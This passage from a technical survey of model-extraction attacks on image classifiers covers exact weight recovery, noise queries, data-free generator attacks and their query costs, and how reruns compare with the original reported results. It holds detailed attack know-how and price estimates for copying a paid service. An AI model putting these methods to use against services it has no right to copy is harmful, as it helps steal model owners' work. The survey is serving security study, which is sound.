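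An exact-recovery attack can also rely partly on training data. Above 100,000 weights, occasional measurement errors began to spoil the exact copies that Jagielski and colleagues made. They repaired the damage by keeping the recovered first layer, correcting only its biases, and training the rest. This brought a network of 400,000 weights to 99.31% fidelity. The repair used training data, although the main step of the attack did not.

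Exact recovery therefore refutes premise 1 as a general claim. For small ReLU networks with a known design, the network's outputs on noise can completely or almost completely determine its behavior on real inputs. Exact recovery doesn't rule out the narrower claim that when a network is too large for equation solving, a surrogate that matches its outputs on artificial inputs may still be wrong on real ones.

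### Why large networks are out of reach

Carlini and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the architecture, can submit any numbers as input, and sees the full output. They also assume that the network uses ReLUs and calculates with 64-bit numbers. Recent work has relaxed some of these assumptions. Besides the hard-label attacks, *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* (2026) and *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* (2026) address networks whose architecture the attacker does not know.

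Limited numerical precision is harder to get around. The attack compares outputs at inputs that are very close together, so the differences are tiny. In the two-neuron example, a step of 0.0005 from the critical point $(-1, 0)$ raises the output from 5 to 5.0015. A 64-bit number can record this change, but the common 16-bit format has steps of about 0.004 near 5, so the change is lost. A larger step would help in the example, but in a network with thousands of neurons it would cross other bends and mix their effects. Errors also grow from layer to layer. Carlini and colleagues found that an error of one millionth in the first layer grew to one ten-thousandth in the second, which can be enough to prevent recovery of the third. Their method for refining each layer before moving on also relies on precise outputs. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026), which studies extraction from a chip's power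 use, rules out these query attacks for its own targets because those targets are larger convolutional networks that calculate in 16 bits.

Modern network designs are a further obstacle. Smooth activation functions have no critical points, so the method of Canales-Martínez and colleagues does not work on networks that use them. Large language models mostly use smooth functions, and their attention layers multiply internal values by one another, so their output is not piecewise linear.

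Even without these problems, exact recovery would take a very large number of queries. Carlini and colleagues used about 30 queries per weight on their largest network. At that rate, the classifier trained on a billion Instagram pictures, which has 193 million weights, would take 5.7 billion queries, or about $2.8 million at Google's minimum price in 2016. This estimate is crude, because a classifier that returns 1,000 scores at a time reveals more per query, while greater depth makes every step harder. By comparison, Jagielski and colleagues trained their surrogate of the Instagram classifier with about 130,000 queries, all of them real photographs, which is slightly fewer than exact recovery took for a digit network with 12,500 weights.

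## Querying with random noise and with a trained generator

When a target is too large for exact recovery, an attacker without data has to train a surrogate on artificial inputs. Random noise is the easiest kind to generate, and for some targets, a surrogate trained on it performs surprisingly well on real images.

### Black-and-white noise

Roberts, Prabhu and McAteer (2019), in *Model Weight Theft With Just Noise Inputs*, came across the effect by accident. Their target was a small convolutional network, which slides small filters across an image to pick out local patterns. They trained it separately on four datasets of grayscale images with ten classes each. They then generated 600,000 images of 28 by 28 pixels, with each pixel randomly black or white. The chance of a pixel being white was 1% in the first tenth of the images, 11% in the next tenth, and so on up to 91%. They recorded the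 target's soft labels for this noise and trained a surrogate on them. They assumed the attacker knows the target's architecture and has no query limit.

| Dataset | Contents | Target's accuracy | Surrogate's accuracy | Noise pictures in the target's rarest class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwritten digits | 99.0% | 95.9% | 198 |
| KMNIST | Handwritten Japanese characters | 94.8% | 81.2% | 272 |
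| Fashion-MNIST | Clothing | 92.2% | 75.3% | 12 |
| notMNIST | Letters in many typefaces | 88.6% | 10.5% | 3,950 |

Random guessing would give about 10% accuracy, so on the first three datasets most of the surrogate's accuracy came from training on the target's outputs for noise. The training used ordinary gradient descent, with no equation solving. For these small networks, a surrogate trained only on noise can classify most real pictures correctly.

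In the Fashion-MNIST experiment, noise produced too few examples of some classes. The target labeled only 12 of the 600,000 noise pictures as sneakers, where an even split would have given 60,000. Roberts and colleagues gave the rare classes extra weight in training, but this couldn't add information missing from the target's answers. On real pictures, the surrogate labeled most shoes as sandals. It would probably have done worse with hard labels, which would have given it only 12 examples of a sneaker. Soft labels at least include the sneaker's probability for every picture, however small.

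The notMNIST result shows that an attacker needs more than noise that reaches every class. The answers there were the most evenly spread of the four, with thousands of noise pictures in even the rarest class, yet the surrogate classified nearly every real letter as an "e". Presumably the noise triggered each class through patterns that have little to do with how real letters look.

### The kind of noise matters

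In a smaller experiment on MNIST, Roberts and colleagues compared several kinds of noise, using 60,000 pictures and a shorter training run for each. When every pixel was a random shade of gray, with all shades equally likely, the surrogate reached 11.7%. Pixels drawn from a bell curve gave 68.8%, and pixels that were black or white with equal chance gave 76.6%. The best noise came from the Ising model, which physicists use to describe magnets. Each pixel in this noise tends to match its neighbors, so black and white form patches. The surrogate trained on it reached 98.0%, one point below the target and higher than in the main experiment, which used ten times as many pictures.

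Roberts and colleagues attribute the gain to the patches, since neighboring pixels in real pictures also tend to match. That seems right, and it should worry an owner, because an attacker needs no data to know this about pictures. The gray noise may have failed for a simpler reason, which is that evenly distributed shades vary less than pure black and white. A filter that averages over several pixels cancels much of that variation, so the network can barely tell one gray noise picture from another. The best clumping strength was the same for three of the datasets but much higher for notMNIST. An attacker with no real letters to test on could not have found this out, although mixing all the settings, as the 98.0% run did, partly avoids the problem.

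Random noise can also work against classifiers of color photographs. Truong, Walls and colleagues (2020), in *Data-Free Model Extraction*, attacked a classifier trained on SVHN, a collection of photographs of house numbers. Their surrogate reached 84.1% accuracy using only random pixels as queries, compared with 96.2% for the target. On a CIFAR-10 classifier, the same method reached 10.0%, the accuracy of random guessing.

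Truong and colleagues suggest that reading digits is a simpler task, which a network can learn even from random inputs. This is plausible but hard to turn into a prediction, because printed letters do not seem harder to read than handwritten Japanese characters, yet noise failed on the letters. Roberts and colleagues propose measuring a dataset's complexity by using noise to extract a network trained on it, then dividing the surrogate's accuracy by the target's. By that measure, noise would work on simple tasks by definition. An owner whose classifier does something simple should not count on noise failing, but these experiments don't show how simple a task must be for noise to work.

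### Training a generator to find disagreement

Even when noise works, most of it is wasted, because once the surrogate agrees with the target on one kind of noise, more of that kind improves it very little. Truong and colleagues therefore replace the noise source with a generator, a network that turns a list of random numbers $z$ into a picture $G(z)$, and train it to produce pictures on which the surrogate and the target disagree. Kariyappa, Prakash and Qureshi developed nearly the same attack at the same time in *MAZE* (2020). Both groups adapted it from distillation methods for model owners who have lost their training data but still have the weights.

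The arrangement resembles a generative adversarial network, or GAN, in which a generator trains against a second network that learns to tell its pictures from real ones. Here there are no real pictures. The generator starts from random weights, and its only guide is the difference between the target's answers and the surrogate's. The attack repeats the following steps until the query budget runs out:

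1. The generator produces a batch of pictures, and the attacker changes the generator's weights so that the two networks' answers to such pictures move further apart.
2. The generator, now held fixed, produces a new batch. The attacker queries the target with it and changes the surrogate's weights to bring its answers closer to the target's.
3. The attacker repeats the second step several times before returning to the first.

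With $f$ for the target, $\hat f$ for the surrogate and $\mathcal{L}$ for the measure of disagreement, the goal is

$$\min_{\hat f}\,\max_{G}\;\mathbb{E}_{z}\left[\mathcal{L}\big(f(G(z)),\,\hat f(G(z))\big)\right]$$

where $\mathbb{E}_z$ is the average over random lists $z$. The attacker trains the surrogate to make this number small and the generator to make it large.

The choice of $\mathcal{L}$ turned out to matter a great deal. Most work on distillation uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

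$$\mathcal{L}_{KL}(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} f(x)_k \log\frac{f(x)_k}{\hat f(x)_k}$$

which compares probabilities. Truong and colleagues instead add up the differences between the scores $v_k$ and $s_k$ that the target and the surrogate compute just before the softmax:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\ell_1}(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} |v_k - s_k|$$

Suppose the surrogate's only error is a small amount $\delta$ in the score of one class, to which it gives probability $p$. The $\ell_1$ loss is then $|\delta|$, and its slope is 1 however small $\delta$ becomes. The KL divergence is roughly $p(1-p)\delta^2/2$, and its slope, $p(1-p)\delta$, shrinks toward zero with the error. As the surrogate improves, the KL divergence therefore gives the generator a weaker signal for finding the remaining mistakes. Truong and colleagues could not prove this for the generator's training in general, but they measured the shrinking gradients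 in their experiments. On CIFAR-10, the KL version of the attack reached 76.7% and the $\ell_1$ version reached 88.1%.

An attacker can almost recover the scores from the probabilities a service returns. The logarithm of each probability equals the score minus a constant that is the same for every class. For example, the softmax turns scores of 2, 0 and −2 into probabilities of about 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016, whose logarithms are −0.14, −2.14 and −4.14. Subtracting the average of these logarithms, −2.14, gives back 2, 0 and −2. This works whenever the true scores average zero, as they very nearly did in the three networks that Truong and colleagues checked. Without this correction, the attack on CIFAR-10 reached only 73.2%.

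With 20 million queries, the full attack produced a surrogate with 88.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10, or 0.92 times the target's 95.5%. On SVHN, 2 million queries were enough to reach 95.2%, one point below the target. Images the generator produced late in the CIFAR-10 attack looked nothing like the animals and vehicles in the dataset. Judging by eye, Premise 2, that the attacker's inputs are not close to real ones, therefore holds, but the attack still worked.

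### Estimating a gradient from extra queries

Training the surrogate is straightforward because the attacker owns it and can calculate how each of its weights affects the loss. The generator is harder to train because its pictures pass through the target, and the attacker cannot calculate how the target's scores would change if a picture changed slightly.

The attacker can measure the response instead. The method, called forward differences, changes a picture $x$ by a small step $\epsilon$ in a random direction $u_i$, queries the target again and notes how much the loss changes. Averaged over $m$ directions, the estimate is

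$$\nabla \mathcal{L}(x) \approx \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} d\,\frac{\mathcal{L}(x+\epsilon u_i)-\mathcal{L}(x)}{\epsilon}\,u_i$$

where $d$ is the number of values in the picture. A CIFAR-10 picture has 32 × 32 pixels in three colors, so $d$ is 3,072, far fewer than the millions of weights in a generator. Once the attacker knows roughly how the picture should change, ordinary calculation gives the changes to the generator's weights.

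Truong and colleagues estimated the gradient from a single random direction per picture. In 3,072 dimensions, such a direction is almost at right angles to the true gradient, with an average cosine of about 0.014 (1 would be a perfect match). The measurement mostly shows whether to move forward or backward along that direction, which was enough to train the surrogate. When the researchers reversed this forward-or-backward result at random half of the time, the surrogate never got beyond 20%.

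The formula also gives the cost. In each round the attacker trains the generator on $n_G$ batches of $B$ pictures, and each picture takes one query plus $m$ more for the changed versions. Training the surrogate on $n_S$ batches takes one query per picture. A round therefore costs

$$Q_{\text{round}} = B\,\big(n_G(m+1) + n_S\big)$$

With the paper's settings of $B = 256$, $n_G = 1$, $m = 1$ and $n_S = 5$, each round uses 256 × 7 = 1,792 queries. The budget of 20 million queries allows about 11,160 rounds, and five sevenths of it, about 14 million queries, goes to training the surrogate. With ten directions instead of one, a round uses 4,096 queries and the surrogate's share drops to 31%. Ten directions give a better gradient, but the attack then needed 20 million queries to reach 85% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 10 million with one direction.

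### Two surrogates instead of one

Beetham, Kardan and colleagues (2023), in *Dual Student Networks for Data-Free Model Stealing*, found a way to do without the extra queries. They train two surrogates, $\hat f_1$ and $\hat f_2$, from different random weights, and train the generator to make these two disagree. The attacker owns both and can calculate the gradient exactly. The method relies on the triangle inequality,

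$$\|\hat f_1(x) - \hat f_2(x)\| \;\le\; \|\hat f_1(x) - f(x)\| + \|\hat f_2(x) - f(x)\|$$

If the two surrogates give different answers to a picture, at least one of them must differ from the target by at least half the difference between them, so the picture is worth a query. But the surrogates can also agree on an answer that differs from the target's, and the generator gets no signal from that shared mistake.

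A round now takes 1,280 queries instead of 1,792. With soft labels, accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 88.1% to 91.3%. On CIFAR-100, the new attack reached 45.3%, while the method of Truong and colleagues reached 26.5% against a target with 78% accuracy.

Beetham and colleagues also used their surrogates to attack the target. With each one, they made tiny changes to CIFAR-10 pictures, at most 3 steps out of 255 in any pixel, and counted how often the changed pictures fooled the target. Changes computed on the two-surrogate copy succeeded 91% of the time, compared with 55% for a substitute network trained on the target's own photographs without ever querying the target. For this attack, millions of the target's answers to artificial pictures were more useful than the original data.

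### Hard labels and missing classes

Forward differences estimate the target's gradient from small changes in its output probabilities. If the service returns only the top class, a tiny change to the input almost never changes the answer, and the attacker learns nothing about the gradient. Beetham and colleagues adapted the one-surrogate attack to hard labels as well as they could, and its accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 68.4%. Their two-surrogate version, which doesn't need the target's gradient, reached 78.7%. On CIFAR-100, the two attacks reached only 6.9% and 9.8%, respectively.

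They suspect that the generator is to blame, since nothing in its loss spreads the pictures over all 100 classes. This is the sneaker problem again. Sanyal, Addepalli and Babu (2022), in *Towards Data-Free Model Stealing in a Hard Label Setting*, had already proposed a remedy, an extra term for the generator to minimize:

$$\mathcal{L}_{div} = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\alpha_k\log\alpha_k$$

Here $\alpha_k$ is the probability that the surrogate gives to class $k$, averaged over a batch. The term is 0 if every picture in the batch falls into one class, and reaches its minimum of about −2.3 if the batch covers ten classes evenly. Their generator also began by imitating 50,000 computer-drawn pictures of triangles, rectangles, ellipses and circles. Beetham and colleagues object that this isn't truly data-free, but the shapes, like the Ising noise, contain only very general information about what pictures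 look like. The attack reached 84.5% on CIFAR-10 with 8 million hard-label queries and 43.6% on CIFAR-100 with 10 million. The extra term alone added about 6 points in a test on CIFAR-10.

*DisGUIDE* (Rosenthal, Enouen and colleagues, 2023) combined the disagreement of two surrogates with a diversity term and a memory of past queries, which the attacker can train on again without querying the target. *CaBaGE* (Rosenthal, Liang and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, uses eight generators. They produce 1,000 pictures, and the attacker sends only 250 of them, chosen to cover the classes evenly and to include those on which the surrogates disagree most. With hard labels, the attacker doesn't need to know how many classes there are, and adds each one to the surrogate when the target first returns it. On CIFAR-100, with 10 million queries and no photographs, the surrogate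 reached 64.5% accuracy from hard labels and 76.0% from soft ones, compared with 77.5% for the target.

*Exploring Query Efficient Data Generation towards Data-free Model Stealing* (Pei, Lyu and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack designed to use far fewer queries. It trains a generator to produce pictures that lie close to the surrogate's class boundaries and are spread out along them. It also reuses the target's answers. If the surrogate and the target agree on a picture, flipping or rotating it seldom changes the target's label, so the attacker can train on the altered picture without another query. With hard labels, the copies scored 80.2% on MNIST after 5,000 queries, 43.9% on CIFAR-10 after 30,000, and 22.3% on CIFAR-100 after 200,000. These scores are well above guessing, but the copies would probably be too inaccurate to sell.

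Claims about small query budgets need checking. Rosenthal, Liang and colleagues examined the published code of IDEAL, an earlier low-budget attack, and found that it sent many altered versions of each picture but counted them as one query. On the CIFAR datasets, the true number of queries was 162 times the stated one, or 40.5 million instead of 250,000. When held to the stated budget, IDEAL reached 20.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 94% for the target model.

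### Accuracy that rises and falls

All of these attacks change the generator while the surrogate is learning from it. Each update changes the kind of pictures the surrogate sees, and it can forget what it learned from the old kind as it adapts to the new. Nguyen, Le and Le-Khac (2025) tracked this in *Stabilizing Data-Free Model Extraction* by testing the surrogate on real CIFAR-10 pictures throughout a DisGUIDE attack. It scored 51.4% after 7.4 million queries and 74.1% after 8.8 million.

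An attacker without real pictures would not have noticed the drop, because such an attacker can measure agreement only on generated pictures, which also keep changing. An attacker who ran out of money at 7.4 million queries would therefore have a poor copy without knowing that it was poor or that a much better one had existed a little earlier. The low point was a sharp dip from the average of 73.4% over that quarter of the budget. An attacker could reduce the risk by saving several versions of the surrogate and combining their predictions by vote, though Nguyen and colleagues did not test this.

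Their own remedy, MetaDFME, slows the generator down. At each round the attacker copies the generator and trains the copy for two steps, to increase the disagreement between two surrogates and balance the classes. The copy then makes the pictures for that round. Afterward the weights of the original generator, $\theta$, move only part of the way toward those of the copy, $\hat\theta$:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \epsilon\,(\hat\theta - \theta)$$

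Here $\epsilon$ sets the fraction. The original generator therefore keeps what the copies from many rounds have in common, and each new copy starts from there. Between 2.5 and 5 million hard-label queries on CIFAR-10, the surrogate averaged 76.4%, compared with 61.2% for DisGUIDE. By the last quarter of the budget, the difference had shrunk to 2 points. The main benefit is therefore that the surrogate improves earlier and more steadily, which is very useful to an attacker who cannot tell when to stop.

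### Original results and reruns

After 10 million hard-label queries, MetaDFME reached 85.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10, where the target had 95.6%, and 56.4% on CIFAR-100, where the target had 77.3%. On SVHN, it came within one percentage point of the target after 2 million queries. Nguyen and colleagues also reran two older attacks, which did worse than the original papers had reported.

| Attack | Answers | Queries (CIFAR-10 / CIFAR-100) | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
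|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truong and colleagues, as first reported | Soft | 20 million / not tested | 88.1% | – |
| The same attack, rerun in 2025 | Soft | 30 million / 30 million | 59.1% | 24.3% |
| Beetham and colleagues | Soft | 20 million / 20 million | 91.3% | 45.3% |
| Sanyal and colleagues | Hard | 8 million / 10 million | 84.5% | 43.6% |
| DisGUIDE, as first reported | Hard | 8 million / 10 million | 87.9% | 58.7% |
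| DisGUIDE, rerun in 2025 | Hard | 10 million / 10 million | 81.8% | 50.2% |
| CaBaGE | Hard | 8 million / 10 million | 89.3% | 64.5% |
| CaBaGE | Soft | 20 million / 10 million | 94.4% | 76.0% |
| MetaDFME | Hard | 10 million / 10 million | 85.2% | 56.4% |

The largest gap between reported and rerun results is for the attack that started this line of work. Truong and colleagues reported a copy with 0.92 times the target's accuracy after 20 million queries, and 89.9% accuracy after 30 million. The rerun with 30 million queries reached only 59.1%, or 0.62 times the target's accuracy. The difference can't be due to a harder target, because both groups attacked a network of the same design with practically the same accuracy.

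One difference is the scaling of the inputs. The generator produces pixel values between −1 and 1. Nguyen and colleagues noticed that the code for DisGUIDE scales the target's training pictures to the same range, so the generator's output automatically matches it. They consider this an unfair advantage, since an outsider would rarely know the range, and left the scaling out of all their experiments. If a target was trained on pixel values between 0 and 1, for example, half of the generator's range lies outside the range of its training data.

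Their objection is fair for a bare network but less so for a commercial service, which usually accepts ordinary image files and does the scaling itself. The attacker only has to send a valid file. But image files create another difficulty for the attack of Truong and colleagues. A standard file stores 256 levels per color, which are about 0.008 apart on a scale from −1 to 1. The attack estimates its gradient with steps of 0.001, so rounding would erase most of each step. Methods that compare two surrogates don't have this problem.

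Scaling may account for much of the drop in DisGUIDE's results, which was 6 points on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 on CIFAR-100, but it seems unlikely to explain a drop of about 30 points by itself. The learning rate, which sets how far the weights move at each step, may have contributed. Truong and colleagues started their generator at 0.0005, while Nguyen and colleagues give 0.1 for the generator in their experiments, 200 times as much. They report no run of the older attack that changes only one of these settings, so the cause remains unclear. On CIFAR-100, the rerun's 24.3% is close to the 26.5% that Beetham and colleagues found with the same attack, so the weakness there probably lies in the method.

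Truong and colleagues had a similar experience when they tried to reproduce *MAZE*, whose authors declined to share their code. They got no further than 45.6% on CIFAR-10. Attacks of this kind evidently depend on well-chosen settings. A researcher finds these by trying several and testing each surrogate on real pictures, which a data-free attacker does not have. Rosenthal, Liang and colleagues name this as a limitation of their own attack and therefore keep most settings the same for all targets. The figures in the table are best read as what a data-free attack can achieve once somebody has found settings that work.

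### The price of a copy

Premise 5 is that the query budget is too small to make up for the missing data. The 20 million queries in Truong and colleagues' attack would cost $10,000 at Google's minimum price in 2016, about four times the $2,400 it costs to have CIFAR-10 labeled. The premise seems to hold for that attack.

Later attacks can cost less than labeling the data. With soft labels, CaBaGE needed 2.4 million queries on average to reach 69.5% accuracy on CIFAR-100, which would cost about $1,200 at the same price per query. The copy is 8 points less accurate than the target but still a usable classifier. CIFAR-100 has as many pictures as CIFAR-10, so labeling it at the same rate would cost $2,400, enough to buy 4.8 million queries. With hard labels, CaBaGE took 6.1 million queries, or about $3,000, to reach 58.7%, so the attacker would do better to pay for labels.

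So premise 5 is probably false for a cheap service that returns soft labels and sets no query limit, and more plausible for one that returns only the top class. The estimate leaves out the queries used to find good settings, which Truong and colleagues state their budgets exclude, and the risk that a service might notice millions of meaningless pictures from one customer. It also leaves out the cost of collecting real pictures. If these are hard to get, as medical scans are, an attacker might reasonably pay far more than $2,400 for queries.

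### Larger pictures and more classes

A CIFAR picture contains 3,072 values, while a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size for image classifiers, contains 150,528. At the larger size, a single random direction matches the true gradient about seven times less well, with an average cosine of 0.002. Attacks that compare two surrogates avoid this problem, but their generators still have to find informative pictures in a much larger space.

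Rosenthal, Liang and colleagues tested CaBaGE on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes and pictures of 64 by 64 pixels. After 2 million hard-label queries, the surrogate reached 15.4% accuracy, compared with the target's 59.3%. With the same budget on CIFAR-100, it reached 43.8%, compared with the target's 77.5%. The number of classes can't fully explain such drops. Beetham and colleagues used 2 million soft-label queries to extract a classifier for 43 kinds of German traffic sign, and their surrogate reached 96.4%, close to the target's 97.2%. Traffic signs, like digits, are flat symbols that vary little within a class, while photographs of one kind of animal vary much more. Larger pictures aren't always harder either. With 250,000 queries and a target of the same design, CaBaGE reached 46.8% on a selection of ImageNet photographs and 33.4% on CIFAR-10.

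*DiMEx* (2026) proposes an attack that uses a pretrained image generator and compares it with the method of Truong and colleagues on STL-10, a set of 96-by-96-pixel photographs in ten classes. After 2,000 queries, the surrogate built with the method of Truong and colleagues agreed with the target on 12.4% of pictures, hardly better than guessing. But with the original settings, 2,000 queries cover little more than one of the thousands of rounds that the attack normally takes. The comparison shows that a generator with random weights starts slowly, which matters if the service cuts customers off early, but it does not show how well the same attack would work on such photographs after 10 million queries.

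The study *Dagger* (2026) reports that an attack with a trained generator also works without real data on networks that classify graphs (sets of points joined by links, such as users and their friendships). As on images, training is unstable and the attack needs a massive number of queries.

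## How much better data, a stronger surrogate and more queries help

Generator attacks make up for missing data with millions of queries. An attacker with the same money could instead gather real photographs, start the surrogate from a pretrained network or choose queries more carefully. Researchers have compared these options, mostly on CIFAR-10, by changing one part of an attack and keeping the rest fixed. Better pictures and pretraining both help a lot, while a larger surrogate helps little.

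### Borrowed photographs

Before building their generator, Truong and colleagues tested how closely the attacker's pictures must resemble the training pictures. They attacked a CIFAR-10 classifier and a house-number classifier with pictures from existing datasets. Each attack used soft labels and at most 50,000 different pictures. The table gives the surrogates' accuracy.

| Attacker's pictures | CIFAR-10 target (95.5% accurate) | SVHN target (96.2% accurate) |
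|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles) | 95.2% | 96.0% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 other classes) | 93.5% | – |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 66.6% | 96.3% |
| SVHN, only five of the ten digits | – | 96.1% |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 37.2% | 89.5% |
| Random pixels | 10.0% | 84.1% |

For the CIFAR-10 target, the attack worked better with images similar to the original training data. CIFAR-100 images worked almost as well as the originals. The two datasets have different classes, but both come from the same larger collection of small photographs. Images of house numbers and handwritten digits did far worse, even though Truong and colleagues tried several training settings and reported the best result.

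The results for the house-number target are harder to explain by similarity to the original training data. Photographs of animals and vehicles produced a copy that read digits with 96.0% accuracy, while handwritten digits from MNIST, which belong to the same ten classes as the house numbers, produced one with only 89.5%. The variety of the photographs probably mattered more than sharing the target's subject. Color photographs contain many kinds of edges, textures and shading, while MNIST pictures are all white strokes on black. The simplicity of reading digits may also have helped, as with random noise.

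To vary closeness gradually, Truong and colleagues blended pictures pixel by pixel:

$$x_{in} = (1-\lambda)\,x_t + \lambda\,x_s$$

Here $x_t$ is a CIFAR-10 photograph, $x_s$ is a picture from another dataset, and $\lambda$ is the weight given to $x_s$ in the mixture. With $\lambda = 0.25$, a pixel with brightness 200 in a photograph of a frog and 40 in a picture of a house number becomes 160. The surrogate's accuracy fell as $\lambda$ rose from 0 to 1, whether the other pictures were house numbers or handwritten digits.

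The test confirms that the attack works less well as its data move away from the original data. But every blend with $\lambda$ below 1 still contains a faint CIFAR-10 photograph, so the test measures the effect of diluting the original data. An attacker without that data is limited to $\lambda = 1$ and can improve only by finding a better $x_s$.

### The same attack with three kinds of data

Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2025), in *Attackers Can Do Better*, ran a much larger comparison, always with hard labels. They trained three CIFAR-10 targets:

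- SimpleNet, a small network with about 5 million weights, trained from random weights to 91.8% accuracy
- ResNet-34, a common image network with about 21 million weights, also trained from random weights, to 93.6%
- a second ResNet-34, pretrained on ImageNet, which reached 97.1%

Each target was attacked 180 times, once for every combination of three surrogates, three sources of pictures, five query budgets from 1,000 to 45,000, and four ways of choosing queries.

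One source of pictures was CIFAR-10 itself. The problem-domain data came from CINIC-10, which has the same ten classes but takes most of its pictures from ImageNet. The artificial pictures came from Stable Diffusion, a public image generator that works from written descriptions such as "dog photo". Because "bird photo" kept returning birds of the same size and color, the researchers also requested about 30 specific kinds of bird, from ostriches to nuthatches.

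The table shows the accuracy of a pretrained ResNet-18 surrogate when the attacker chose queries at random and the target was the pretrained ResNet-34, a larger network from the same family.

| Queries | CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10 | Stable Diffusion pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 82.6% | 73.2% | 66.8% |
| 5,000 | 88.7% | 83.8% | 72.0% |
| 10,000 | 92.1% | 86.1% | 70.5% |
| 20,000 | 93.9% | 89.0% | 69.0% |
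| 45,000 | 95.4% | 91.4% | 73.8% |

A thousand original photographs gave higher accuracy than 45,000 artificial images, and 10,000 originals gave slightly higher accuracy than 45,000 photographs from CINIC-10. More queries raised accuracy at every step with real photographs, but with artificial images, 45 times as many queries added only 7 points, and accuracy fell between 5,000 and 20,000 queries. This drop suggests scores can vary by a few points from run to run, so small differences in these results mean little.

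The CINIC-10 result should worry an owner most, because ordinary photographs of animals and vehicles are easy to find. However, it may somewhat overstate the attack's success, since CINIC-10 includes the CIFAR-10 pictures, and any that ended up in the attacker's sample would have made the attack easier. Still, premise 2, that the attacker's inputs do not come close to real ones, is a weak protection, at least for common objects.

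An attacker who asks a generator for a picture of a dog already knows that it should be labeled "dog". The pretrained target assigned 96.8% of the artificial pictures held back for validation to the class named in their description, so its hard labels were nearly the same as the ones the attacker already had. A surrogate trained on the attacker's own labels, without any queries, might well have come close to 73.8%. Oliynyk and colleagues did not run this comparison, so their result is weak evidence that the target revealed anything.

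Oddly, artificial pictures worked better when the target was less accurate, which fits this interpretation. The same surrogate reached 78.9% with labels from SimpleNet, which agreed with the descriptions on 88.5% of pictures, and 77.1% with labels from the ResNet-34 trained from random weights, which agreed on 91.4%. Perhaps a target's answers add information mainly where they differ from the description. With only three targets, the pattern could also be due to chance.

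### A larger surrogate or a pretrained one

With 1,000 original photographs as queries, the ResNet-34 surrogate reached 81.6% against the pretrained target, a percentage point less than the smaller ResNet-18. With 45,000 photographs, it reached 96.5%, a point more than ResNet-18. Against the other two targets, the larger surrogate also did worse with 1,000 photographs and about a point better with 45,000. Oliynyk and colleagues conclude that an attacker should match the surrogate's size to the amount and difficulty of the available data, and can ignore the size of the target.

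The SimpleNet surrogate did much worse, reaching 48.1% after 1,000 queries and 90.1% after 45,000. It is smaller than the two ResNets and started from random weights, while they had been pretrained on ImageNet. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of size from that of pretraining.

Pretraining is probably the main cause of the ResNet-18's advantage. SimpleNet is large enough for the task, since the same design reached 91.8% as a target. Its disadvantage shrank from 34 points to 5 as the number of original photographs grew, as would be expected if it lacked examples more than capacity. With artificial pictures, the gap was still wide after 45,000 queries, when SimpleNet reached 51.0% and the ResNet-18 reached 73.8%. The study didn't test a ResNet-18 trained from random weights, which would have settled the question, and other work offers little help. Of the 47 papers Oliynyk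 and colleagues reviewed, only 18 state whether the surrogate was pretrained, and only two of those tested surrogates both with and without pretraining.

Among pretrained surrogates, the choice of design often matters little. In *On the Limitations of Model Stealing with Uncertainty Quantification Models*, Pape, Däubener and colleagues (2023) tried two designs against three targets on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, and the fidelity of the two designs never differed by more than 1.4 points. They also averaged the predictions of six networks of different designs, hoping that individual errors would cancel out. This raised fidelity by 0.1 to 1.8 points over the better single network but required much more computation.

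The choice of surrogate can matter more on harder tasks. In *Examining the Threat Landscape*, Raj and Varma (2025) gave their attacker 5,000 ImageNet photographs and hard labels, whatever the target's task. One target, a vision transformer (a network that processes a picture as a set of patches), classified 67 kinds of indoor scene. A pretrained ResNet-34 surrogate matched its predictions on 25.4% of test pictures, while a large pretrained transformer matched them on 46.8%. But against some of the weaker targets, the ResNet did as well as the transformers or better.

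So premise 3, that the surrogate brings no relevant knowledge, is usually false for photographs of everyday things, because anyone can download a network pretrained on millions of them. The premise may still hold for a task unlike anything in the public collections. The indoor-scene results are also a reason not to generalize from CIFAR-10. Even when both networks were large transformers, the surrogate reached 59.0% accuracy, compared with 87.4% for the target.

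### Why the target's mistakes are harder to copy

If $a$ is the target's accuracy, $c$ the share of its correct answers that the surrogate repeats, and $w$ the share of its mistakes that the surrogate repeats, then the surrogate's fidelity is

$$F = a\,c + (1-a)\,w$$

Oliynyk and colleagues measured how often surrogates repeated their targets' correct answers and mistakes. Each surrogate had the same design as its target and was trained on 45,000 original photographs. The pretrained ResNet-34 target was right on 9,714 of the 10,000 test pictures, and its surrogate gave the same answer on 9,537 of these, or 98.2%. The surrogate also repeated 147 of the target's 286 mistakes, or 51.4%. For the other ResNet-34 target, the surrogate repeated 98.4% of the correct answers but only 21.1% of the mistakes. For SimpleNet, it repeated 94.8% of the correct answers and 43.6% of the mistakes.

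A surrogate can get most of the correct answers by learning the task, but the target's mistakes depend partly on accidents of its training, such as its starting weights. Many networks will misclassify a cat that looks like a dog, so the 51.4% includes some matches that would have occurred without any copying. Oliynyk and colleagues suspect that mistakes match more often when the target and the surrogate are either both pretrained or both trained from random weights. That would explain why the share was lowest for the ResNet-34 target trained from random weights, since its surrogate was pretrained.

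Because $c$ is normally much higher than $w$, a more accurate target tends to be copied with higher fidelity. Oliynyk and colleagues go further and describe the target's accuracy as a limit on fidelity. The formula shows that it isn't one. Fidelity is higher than the target's accuracy whenever

$$(1-a)\,w > a\,(1-c)$$

that is, whenever the surrogate repeats more of the target's mistakes than it misses of the correct answers. This happened once in their own results. A ResNet-34 surrogate missed 141 of SimpleNet's correct answers and repeated 160 of its mistakes, giving a fidelity of 91.95% for a target with 91.76% accuracy.

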